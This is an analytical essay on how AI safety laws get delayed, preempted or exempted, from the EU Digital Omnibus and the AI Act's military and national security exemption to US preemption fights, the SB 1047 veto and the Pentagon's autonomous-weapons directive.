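A president who puts pressure on a regulator leaves the safety statute in place, but legislators can change the statute itself. A company that wants relief from a safety duty usually benefits more from a change in the statute, because even an independent regulator cannot enforce a duty that legislators have repealed or postponed.

### Promises that are costly to keep

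The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one to carry out later, even though nobody has changed their goals or learned anything unexpected. In one of their examples, a government does best to announce that it will never build flood defences on a flood plain, because people who believe the announcement will build their houses elsewhere. But once there are houses on the plain, the government does better to protect them. People who foresee this build there anyway, and the government ends up paying for the defences.

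A safety law with a future start date can fail because developers expect it to be delayed. Suppose legislators ban the sale of untested models, starting in two years. Preparing for the test costs a developer $3 million, and a developer that isn't ready when the ban begins will lose $20 million in sales. It should prepare if it thinks the chance of the ban starting on time is above 15%. If most developers prepare, the public loses few useful products when the ban begins. If few do, legislators must either take useful products off the market or postpone the ban, and they will probably postpone it. Developers who expect this have a reason not to prepare, which makes a delay more likely. If the ban is postponed, a developer that prepared for it has wasted $3 million and will be less likely to trust the next start date.

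Kydland and Prescott suggested that new economic rules might take effect only after two years, to make policy hard to change quickly. Legislators could adopt a similar delay for changes to safety law, but their successors could repeal it by an ordinary majority, because one legislature generally cannot bind the next outside a constitution. This makes it harder to ensure that safety rules last, but it also lets voters get rid of bad ones.

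Legislators can at least decide what happens if their successors do nothing. Under a sunset clause, a provision expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. The 1994 US ban on many semi-automatic firearms had a ten-year sunset clause. Congress did not renew the ban, so it ended in 2004 without its opponents having to win a repeal vote.

In the United States, Congress can also displace a state's safety rules. Some federal laws override only weaker state rules, while others also override stricter ones. The Clean Air Act mostly lets states set stricter emission limits for factories and power stations, but federal law does not let them set stricter limits on radiation from nuclear plants. Around 1970, Minnesota tried to limit a new reactor's radioactive releases more strictly than the Atomic Energy Commission had. The reactor's owner sued, and the federal courts struck down the state's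 limits.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates certain uses of AI as well as general-purpose models. It classes a system as high-risk if it is used in areas such as hiring, education, policing or critical infrastructure, or if it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device. Providers must manage the risks of these systems, document the systems, allow for human oversight and make them accurate and secure. Some of these duties mainly protect against discrimination, but others could prevent deaths.

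In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the duties for high-risk AI systems. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties were due to start. According to Cooley, duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and duties for AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

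The official reason was that the necessary technical standards were not ready. Standards bodies are supposed to turn the Act's general duties into detailed specifications, and authorities presume that a company complies if it follows those specifications. The law's preamble adds that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities, and concludes that keeping the 2026 date would have raised costs too much. *AI omnibus* (2026), a paper from the European technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, described the need for a delay as widely acknowledged.

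Critics accept that the standards were late but blame the Commission for responding by reopening the law. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis by several European campaign groups, argues that the Commission should have provided guidance, resources and timely work on standards. It also warns that powerful companies will now treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. This is Kydland and Prescott's time-inconsistency problem, except that the companies did not cause all of the delay. Public bodies missed their own deadlines, and the Commission then cited the late standards as a reason to reopen the law.

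Some products will also remain exempt after the delay ends, because a system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. The 2024 Act already had a rule of this kind, but the delay extended it to products launched during another 16 months.

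Evidence of outside pressure is fairly strong. *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, quoted a senior EU official as saying the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration about adjustments to the Act. European officials feared that Trump, if provoked, could start a trade war or cut off weapons and intelligence for Ukraine. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU remained "fully behind the AI Act and its objectives". Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the wider package of proposals with technology companies' demands, article by article. The overlap shows that these companies got much of what they wanted, but European businesses and some member states had also asked for relief. Because the standards were missing, the EU might well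 have postponed the duties even without American pressure.

The Commission's evidence was weak. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, reports that the Commission carried out no full impact assessment. The Commission argued that the changes were targeted and technical, with no real alternatives to compare. But it could have compared the delay with keeping the original date, and estimated the danger to people from leaving high-risk systems without these safeguards for longer. Its supporting document counted only savings. For example, one proposal would have let companies stop registering systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk. The Commission put the saving at €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in total, but did not estimate how much harder it would become to catch companies that had judged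 wrongly.

Parliament and the governments rejected that proposal, although companies may now register less information. They also made other parts of the law stricter. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) credits this ban to Parliament, since it was not in the Commission's proposal. The AI Office also gained sole supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with powers to inspect and fine. These improvements do not help a patient or job applicant affected by a high-risk system in 2027.

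### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors from 2026, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After obtaining amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

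Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, so it could miss dangerous smaller models and give the public a false sense of security. He then asked experts for advice, and their report helped shape SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 left out the vetoed bill's shutdown duty, audits and ban on releasing dangerous models.

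Newsom's veto did not override a requirement, because the bill had never become law, although his stated reason for it fits poorly with his later decision to sign SB 53. That law also singles out models by the computing power used to train them and developers by their revenue. The two texts differ mainly in how much they demand. That difference could justify his decisions if his main concern had been the burden on companies, since a badly placed threshold does less damage when it triggers only a duty to publish. But he had put more weight on the dangers the bill would fail to cover.

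### Federal attempts to stop state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. It would have displaced those laws without creating any federal duties in their place. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

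President Trump then turned to executive power. In an order signed on 11 December 2025, described in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), he told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly displace some state AI rules. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to displace state law. He is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, though the administration can ask a court to find the statute invalid.

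The administration may be able to block or weaken state AI laws without winning in court. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A state House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill then failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

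Colorado's legislators had their own doubts about the 2024 law, so the lawsuits may only have sped up the change. Other states resisted pressure. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it. Fiefia himself beat a sitting state senator by more than two to one in June's Republican primary.

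### From a three-year ceiling to a federal floor

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in a discussion draft. It combined federal safety duties with a three-year preemption of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. States could still regulate how people use AI. In an explanatory document, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, but the draft itself did not distinguish federalizing those laws from displacing them.

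Unlike the sunset on the 1994 firearms ban, which ended a safety rule, the freeze's sunset would have automatically restored states' powers after three years unless companies persuaded Congress to renew the freeze. This would help protect against Congress passing one law and then forgetting the subject, though it may still be too slow for AI. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze and predicted that companies would use it to challenge other state measures in court.

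Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because it would have preempted state law so broadly. Whether he is right depends on what the states would otherwise do. The draft required audits, which neither California nor New York does, and set larger fines than any state, so developers might have faced stricter rules at first. The harm would have come later, if a new danger appeared and the draft kept a state from acting on it before Congress did.

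The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, narrowed the preemption. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The office's summary lists no expiry date. It names the three existing state laws as the clause's targets, although "new" could be read as exempting duties that already apply. A state law letting officials halt a dangerous model might survive, because it falls outside the three areas. State rules for businesses that use AI, child protection laws and state purchasing rules would also survive.

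State attorneys general, whom the president cannot dismiss, could enforce the bill's reporting and audit duties. This would partly make up for the loss of state law. But only the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop or correct a dangerous model.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that replaces this ceiling with a floor, which states could exceed. Courts would sometimes struggle to tell whether a state law is stricter than the federal one. For example, federal law might require every large developer to report incidents within 72 hours, while a state requires reports within 24 hours but only from the three largest. The state's rule is stricter for those three but doesn't apply to the others. A court could sensibly keep the state rule for the three and apply the federal rule to the rest, but if it had to compare the two laws as a whole, it might strike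 down the state's. Congress could avoid this problem by telling courts to compare individual duties.

CCIA's main argument for a single national rule is cost. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion from taxes on the growth he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Companies can reasonably complain about conflicting rules, and CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, points to states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the data needed for verification. But the argument is weaker for frontier safety, where three states have passed laws with largely the same wording.

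Democrats will control the new Congress from January 2027, which makes the floor more likely to pass but does not guarantee it. They will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to proceed, and Trump could veto a bill that passes. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) describes a discussion in Washington on 1 December at which neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in the meantime.

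### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies have spent heavily on lobbying while these laws were under debate. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated in 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions. Meta spent about $24 million on US federal lobbying in 2024, and OpenAI spent about $1.8 million. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, so they overstate spending on AI safety rules.

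Leading the Future, a network of political committees active in the 2026 elections, favours one national AI policy over separate state laws. Its main early backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta funded its own committees for state elections. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

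There is better evidence that such money buys lawmakers' attention than that it buys their votes. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and found little consistent effect on how members of Congress voted. Donors often give to politicians who already agree with them, which makes money look more powerful than it is. But in an experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local campaign donors and told only some of them that the attendees were donors. The offices that were told made senior staff or the member available three to four times as often.

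A committee with $125 million may also influence legislators it never targets, because they can see that sponsoring a safety bill might make them targets. This effect would be hard to detect, since the result is a bill that nobody introduces. The visible results are mixed. The industry got the veto of SB 1047 and the European delay, but it lost the Senate vote by 99 to 1 and failed in Connecticut. The November elections produced a Congress less friendly to preemption.

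The same caution applies to spending in favour of regulation. In June 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to block state laws. Five months later she adopted a floor. The advertisements may have influenced her, but her party had also just won control of Congress and no longer needed to concede as much.

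### When a revision is an override

Defenders of these changes can reply that legislatures are meant to revise laws. The EU's elected Parliament and its member governments both approved the Omnibus, and the majority that chose December 2027 as a start date had as much right to decide as the one that chose August 2026. Legislators also revise safety laws to make them stricter, as Congress did for medicines in 1962. Someone who welcomes that revision cannot object to a delay or a weakening merely because it changes the law.

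The reply shows that legislators were entitled to act, but not that they dealt with the danger. Under Kydland and Prescott's distinction, legislators who learn something new can change the plan and still be consistent with their original purpose. If the legislators of 2024 had known that the standards would be late, they might well have postponed the duties that depended on detailed standards. They would have been less likely to postpone simpler duties, such as keeping records or assigning a person to oversee the system, which a careful company can meet without an official specification.

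The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed three cases in which she had found maladministration in November 2025. They concerned how the Commission had prepared urgent proposals on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farming. In one case, it had given its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment. The cases did not cover the AI proposal, but the Commission had skipped a full impact assessment for that too. The Ombudsman recommended that the Commission define urgency, record who asked for an exception and why, and publish its evidence in time for public debate. In April 2026 the Commission listed what can make a proposal urgent, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action", a criterion that could cover almost any proposal a politician wants quickly.

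Stated reasons and published evidence make an override easier to detect but don't prevent it, because a government can say openly that it prefers growth to safety. Each change in the table is therefore judged mainly by the protection it leaves in place.

| Change | Stated reason | Protection left in place | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delay of high-risk duties | Late standards and authorities | Older product and data protection law | Partial override, limited in time for most systems |
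| Ten-year moratorium (rejected) | Conflicting state rules | No new federal duties | Would have been an override |
| June 2026 draft | One national standard | Federal duties and audits; states regain their powers after three years | Mostly a trade-off, but weak against new dangers |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | One national standard | Stronger federal duties, with no listed sunset on preemption | Trade-off now; could become an override if Congress fails to update it |
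| FRONTIER Act, November revision | A common minimum | Federal duties and any stricter state law | No override |

Legislators who expect pressure for delay can prepare for it when they write the law. The AI Act could have said that if standards were late, companies would still have to meet a few basic duties on the original date, and the rest a year after the standards appeared. A later Parliament could still have repealed this arrangement, but companies would have had a reason to prepare, and the Commission could not have presented a full postponement as the only way to avoid chaos.

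## Exemptions for military and national security uses

Armed forces and intelligence services gained little in 2026 when the EU delayed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, because the Act already exempted the systems they use only for military or security purposes. That exemption has no expiry date, and nobody has to apply for it, justify it or report using it.

### What Article 2(3) exempts

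The exemption for military and national security uses is in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces it with Recital 24, which explains the exemption in the Act's preamble. Recitals do not create duties, but courts use them to interpret a law.

The first paragraph of Article 2(3) preserves member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with national security tasks. This covers a company that runs a surveillance system for an intelligence service as well as the service itself.

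The second paragraph exempts AI systems to the extent that someone sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption therefore depends on the use, not the product. An army that buys an ordinary translation program to read intercepted messages is exempt for that use, while the seller keeps any duties for the civilian product. Because of the word "exclusively", a company cannot escape the Act by adding an army to its customers. Under Recital 24, a system sold for both an exempt purpose and a civilian one must comply with the Act.

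The third paragraph exempts systems that are not sold or deployed in the EU if their output is used there exclusively for military or national security purposes, for example when American software analyses satellite images for a European army.

Anyone can rely on the exemption, including a private company or a police force. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* confirm that it depends only on the purpose of the use. A police force tracking a terrorist cell might be exempt, while a defence ministry screening applicants for office jobs probably is not. The guidelines also call for a narrow reading of the exclusions, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

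Under Recital 24, the Act applies if someone uses a military system for policing, humanitarian work or another civilian purpose, even temporarily. Whoever uses it that way must make sure that it complies.

### How governments won the exemption

The Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Later that year Slovenia, then chairing the talks between governments, proposed exempting national security too. ECNL (2022), a European civil society group, complained that the Slovenian text did not make clear whether the exemption covered systems that companies developed on their own initiative to sell to armies, or whether peacekeeping counted as a military activity. The final Act settles the first question by exempting those systems.

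France pushed hardest for a broad exemption. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) quotes leaked minutes of an ambassadors' meeting on 18 November 2022, where the French representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight other governments, including those of Italy, Sweden and Hungary, supported the French position at a later meeting. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2022) confirms that the ambassadors discussed the Act on 18 November, but it includes a statement only from Germany, so the French quotation depends on the leaked minutes. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported at the time that the position the governments took into talks with Parliament exempted military,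 defence and national security uses.

In the final talks in December 2023, France led a group of countries that wanted the exemption to cover outside contractors, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. They succeeded. But a text the governments proposed during those talks, which Henning published in *The Member States’ Wish List*, applied the "exclusively" clause only to "military or defence purposes" and mentioned national security just once, in the general statement about member states' powers. eucrim's *Parliament and Council Reach Provisional Agreement on World's First AI Rules* describes the deal announced on 9 December in the same way.

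The Act as adopted has "national security" in the "exclusively" clause as well. The governments seem to have restored the words during the technical drafting after the political deal, when few people were watching. The drafters also narrowed the exemption in one place by adding "exclusively" to the paragraph on systems used abroad. A participant from the Parliament's side told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle over the exemption had been one of the toughest, "and we lost it".

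### The Court of Justice on national security

The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Governments have often argued that EU law therefore does not apply when they act on national security grounds. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in a series of cases about data retention laws, which make phone and internet companies store records of who contacted whom, when and from where.

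The leading case is the EU Court of Justice's *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), which concerned French and Belgian data retention laws. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, sets out the court's reasoning. EU law applies when a state makes private companies handle data, even for national security, but not when a state agency gathers the data entirely by itself. The court defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society from activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. A threat to national security must differ in nature and seriousness from the ordinary risk of crime or unrest.

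The court still let governments order companies to retain everyone's data in response to a serious and genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. Such an order must have a time limit, though the government can renew it, and a court or independent authority must be able to review it. In a 2022 case from Ireland, the court refused to let governments treat even very serious crime as a threat to national security.

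These limits have not always changed much in practice. In 2021, France's highest administrative court accepted that the terrorist threat justified general data retention, and the prime minister then renewed the order by annual decree. A government has to justify such an order again to renew it, but the justification can become routine.

Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with the 2020 judgment because the article exempts private companies as well as state agencies. This is only partly convincing, because the court was interpreting an older privacy directive that lacks the AI Act's reference to any "type of entity", and legislators can usually decide what a new regulation covers. She argues more convincingly that EU data protection law still applies when an intelligence service uses data that private companies collected, even if the AI Act exempts that use. The court's definition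 of national security should also help judges reject far-fetched uses of the exemption.

### A targeting system, a border tower and a general-purpose model

Suppose a company develops software that recognises armoured vehicles in a drone's video and proposes them as targets, and sells it only to armies. The AI Act imposes no duties on the company or the armies. Later a police force adapts the software to find wanted people in recorded video of crowds. The Act now applies, and the force may take on the duties of a provider because it has changed the system's purpose. To meet those duties, the force would need records of how the company trained and tested the software. The Act never required the company to keep such records, and an army may have classified any that exist.

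*Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi, who thinks a check at this stage comes too late to examine how developers collected their data. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that military procurement and certification rules are mandatory in practice. Those rules probably produce the wrong kind of records for the police, who need to know how often the software mistakes one face for another, whereas an army's acceptance tests would show how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank. The Act's duties for such a system do not begin until December 2027, so for now only its outright bans restrict the police.

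In the second case, an interior ministry buys camera towers to detect people approaching the border and direct patrols towards them. The Act classes systems for detecting or identifying people in border control as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the ministry could not avoid this classification by having an officer check each alert or by hiring a contractor to run the towers.

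The ministry might instead claim that the towers protect national security. The claim could be sincere, since Poland and Lithuania have described the crossings that Belarus has organised since 2021 as a hybrid attack. But the ministry would probably lose in court. If the towers direct patrols towards ordinary migrants as well as suspected saboteurs, their purpose is not exclusively national security. The Court of Justice also ruled in 2022 that Lithuania could not shut people out of the asylum system merely by declaring an emergency over mass arrivals.

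Taking a ministry to court over an exempt system is difficult because nobody has to register the system. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* points out that even when the Act applies, the police and migration authorities register their systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Governments may also not need the exemption. In 2025 Hungary banned Pride events and authorised facial recognition against people who attended. Tech Policy Press' *When national security becomes a shield for evading AI accountability* reported that the government had not cited national security as a justification, though it easily could.

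In the third case, a developer sells a general-purpose model both to the public and to an army. The public sales bring the model under the Act, so the developer must test it and reduce its risks, while the army's own use remains exempt. The law is less clear if the developer also makes a version without safeguards that only the army can use. Article 2(3) exempts "AI systems" and does not mention models, whereas the exemption for scientific research in the same article covers "AI systems or AI models". On a plain reading, the developer therefore keeps its duties for the military version. The army's government would reply that the first paragraph protects its powers over national security regardless. The wording does not resolve this. This matters because thieves who stole the military version could do as much damage with it as with one on open sale.

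Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will find it profitable to build separate products for exempt uses, which would leave most security systems built to the civilian standard. That may be true of border towers, but it is less likely for frontier models, because removing a model's safeguards costs very little compared with training it.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. A country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international human rights law and the country's democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence entirely, as does the organisation's founding statute of 1949.

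The condition on national security adds little to what other treaties already require of governments, but it prevents them from citing the convention as permission to ignore human rights. Vogiatzoglou finds even this exemption hard to justify, since the older European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on intelligence work, with no obvious harm to security. In 2021 it found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had lacked adequate safeguards, including independent authorisation at the outset.

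### The case for a blanket exemption

Recital 24 of the AI Act justifies the exemption partly on the ground that member states alone are responsible for their national security, so the EU should not supervise their armies and intelligence services. This is a good reason for the EU not to set rules, but not for having no rules at all. National parliaments could pass their own laws on military AI, and the Act leaves them free to do so. The argument is also a weaker reason for exempting the companies that make the systems, since the EU already regulates defence procurement and funds defence research.

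Defenders of the exemption also argue that secrecy is needed, because an enemy who obtained a regulator's file on a targeting system would learn what the system can and cannot recognise. But when the police use high-risk AI, the Act already keeps the technical documents on the authority's premises and allows only inspectors with security clearance to read them. Governments could use the same arrangement for armies, although each additional inspector would slightly increase the risk of a leak.

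Urgency is a better argument for exemption in wartime, when an army under attack cannot wait months for an assessment while its enemy changes tactics every few weeks. Most military purchases take years, however, and the Act already lets police in urgent cases start using a high-risk system before the regulator has approved it, provided that they apply for approval without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they must stop and discard the results. A similar rule for armies would deal with urgent cases without exempting the rest.

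Finally, other law already applies to security agencies. The laws of war restrict whom soldiers may attack, and human rights and data protection law restrict surveillance. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told Maggiore and colleagues that he expected the exemptions to have little practical effect, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that oversight mostly begins after a violation. Her objection is especially strong for safety, because a court can compensate someone for unlawful surveillance but cannot undo the theft of a dangerous model. The rules that require testing in advance are often internal, such as the US directive on autonomous weapons, which the department that wrote it can change.

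Together, these arguments support special procedures for security agencies better than they support an unconditional exemption. The strongest defence of Article 2(3) may be political, since governments that cared this much about the exemption might otherwise have blocked the whole Act, leaving civilians without its protection too.

### One-year exemptions in American environmental law

American environmental law shows how a legislature can let security take priority without exempting the armed forces in advance. Military bases and weapons plants must generally obey the same rules as private companies under the main federal laws on hazardous waste, air pollution and water pollution. Since 1992, states have also been able to fine these sites for breaking the hazardous waste rules.

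The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a particular facility after determining that this is "in the paramount interest of the United States". The exemption lasts at most a year, and the president must make a new determination to renew it. The president may not grant an exemption for lack of money unless he or she has asked Congress for the funds and not received them. Every January the president must tell Congress which exemptions were granted in the past year and why. The president may also exempt whole categories of uniquely military equipment, but must reconsider the need for this every three years.

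| | EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Council of Europe convention | US hazardous waste law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is exempt | Any system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | National security activities, on conditions; all national defence | A particular federal facility |
| Who decides first | The seller or user | Each government | The president |
| Time limit | None | None | One year, renewable |
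| Report to legislators | None | None | Every January, with reasons |

Presidents have rarely exempted federal facilities from pollution laws. In 1980 Jimmy Carter exempted Fort Allen, a military site in Puerto Rico, from several of these laws so that the government could house Haitian and Cuban refugees there. Ronald Reagan renewed the exemption a year later.

The best-known case is the secret Air Force site near Groom Lake in Nevada, often called Area 51. Former workers and the widows of two others sued in 1994, alleging that burning toxic waste in open pits had made people ill. The Environmental Protection Agency inspected the site, but the government did not want to publish the findings. In 1995 Bill Clinton exempted the site from any waste rule that would require it to disclose classified information. The rules on handling the waste still applied. Clinton and George W. Bush renewed the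 exemption every year.

The small number of exemptions suggests that bases could usually obey pollution laws and still do their work. The Defense Department disagreed and in the early 2000s asked Congress for broader exemptions, arguing that case-by-case decisions did not suit constant training. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the department had not made a sound case for them. But exemptions were also rare because enforcement was weak. Nuclear weapons plants polluted their surroundings for decades without any exemption, partly because outsiders had so little power to stop them.

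President Trump has used a related power much more freely. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt any industrial plant, including a private one, from limits on toxic air pollution for up to two years. The president must find that the technology to meet the limits is not available and that national security requires the exemption. No president had used this power before April 2025, when Trump exempted dozens of coal-fired power stations. In July he added chemical plants and other factories. When the EPA wrote the limits, it had concluded that the technology existed. The time limit and the duty to report to Congress did little to restrain Trump, because the law lets the president judge whether the conditions are met.

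### Could this work for classified AI?

A law on military AI could apply safety requirements to the armed forces by default and have inspectors with security clearance check the tests. A minister could exempt a named system from a specific requirement for a year by signing a written finding. The finding would go to a legislative committee that can receive classified information, and the government would publish the number of exemptions each year. The United States does something similar for covert operations, which the president must approve in a written finding and report to the congressional intelligence committees.

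AI systems would be harder to exempt one at a time than military bases, because they change more often and there are far more of them. A developer may update a model every month, so a system that was safe enough to exempt in January could be dangerous by June. An exemption should therefore lapse after any major change to the system. The Pentagon had at least 685 AI projects in 2021, according to the Government Accountability Office, and no minister could examine them all properly. A law could exempt low-risk categories, such as software that schedules repairs, and require individual decisions for frontier models and systems that select targets.

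Renewals could still become a formality, as they seem to have for Groom Lake and French data retention. Requiring new test results with each request would make that less likely. Legislators would also need some way to act on a secret they cannot discuss in public, and withholding money is the most practical. They could not rely on the courts instead, at least in the United States, where judges usually accept the government's word on military secrets.

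Clinton's exemption for Groom Lake let the Air Force withhold classified information but still required it to handle the waste safely. An exemption for a classified model could similarly let the armed forces withhold test results from the public while still requiring them to run the tests and protect the model from theft.

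## Safety rules that armed forces apply to themselves

Where civilian safety law exempts the armed forces, they mostly follow rules they have written for themselves. The best-known AI example is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. The defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress, and the deputy secretary can waive its main safeguard in an emergency. Some other military technologies, such as naval reactors, operate under much firmer internal rules.

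### Which weapons need senior approval

The US Department of Defense first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A drone that searches an area for radar transmitters and destroys any it finds is autonomous, even if someone could call it off. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets an operator has selected, as most homing missiles do.

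All these weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify which levels are appropriate, ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Before the 2023 revision, the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out that Pentagon policy had never used the phrase "human in the loop" (*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*).

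The main safeguard is a review by senior officials, held once before formal development of an autonomous weapon and again before the armed forces field it. Each review requires the approval of three officials, any one of whom can stop the weapon. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

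Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and so are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or drones against objects such as incoming missiles. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some jammers, are also exempt. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed systems at all.

Before development, the reviewers must confirm that the design lets people exercise judgement and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. They must also confirm that the weapon will stop or request instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check the test results and the operators' training. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways, and that someone will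 watch for changes in its surroundings, data and use that could make it fail.

The service that wants a weapon can largely decide whether this demanding list applies. It must document its view that a weapon is exempt, but the Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons advises on this only when asked. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either nobody had proposed a weapon that met the criteria or any such weapon had received a waiver. The services may also have made their weapons fit the exempt categories, either by keeping operators in control, which would be a success for the directive, or by only relabelling the weapons to evade it.

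### The waiver for urgent military need

Any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers, and it does not require the deputy secretary to publish reasons or tell Congress. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the waiver a significant loophole.

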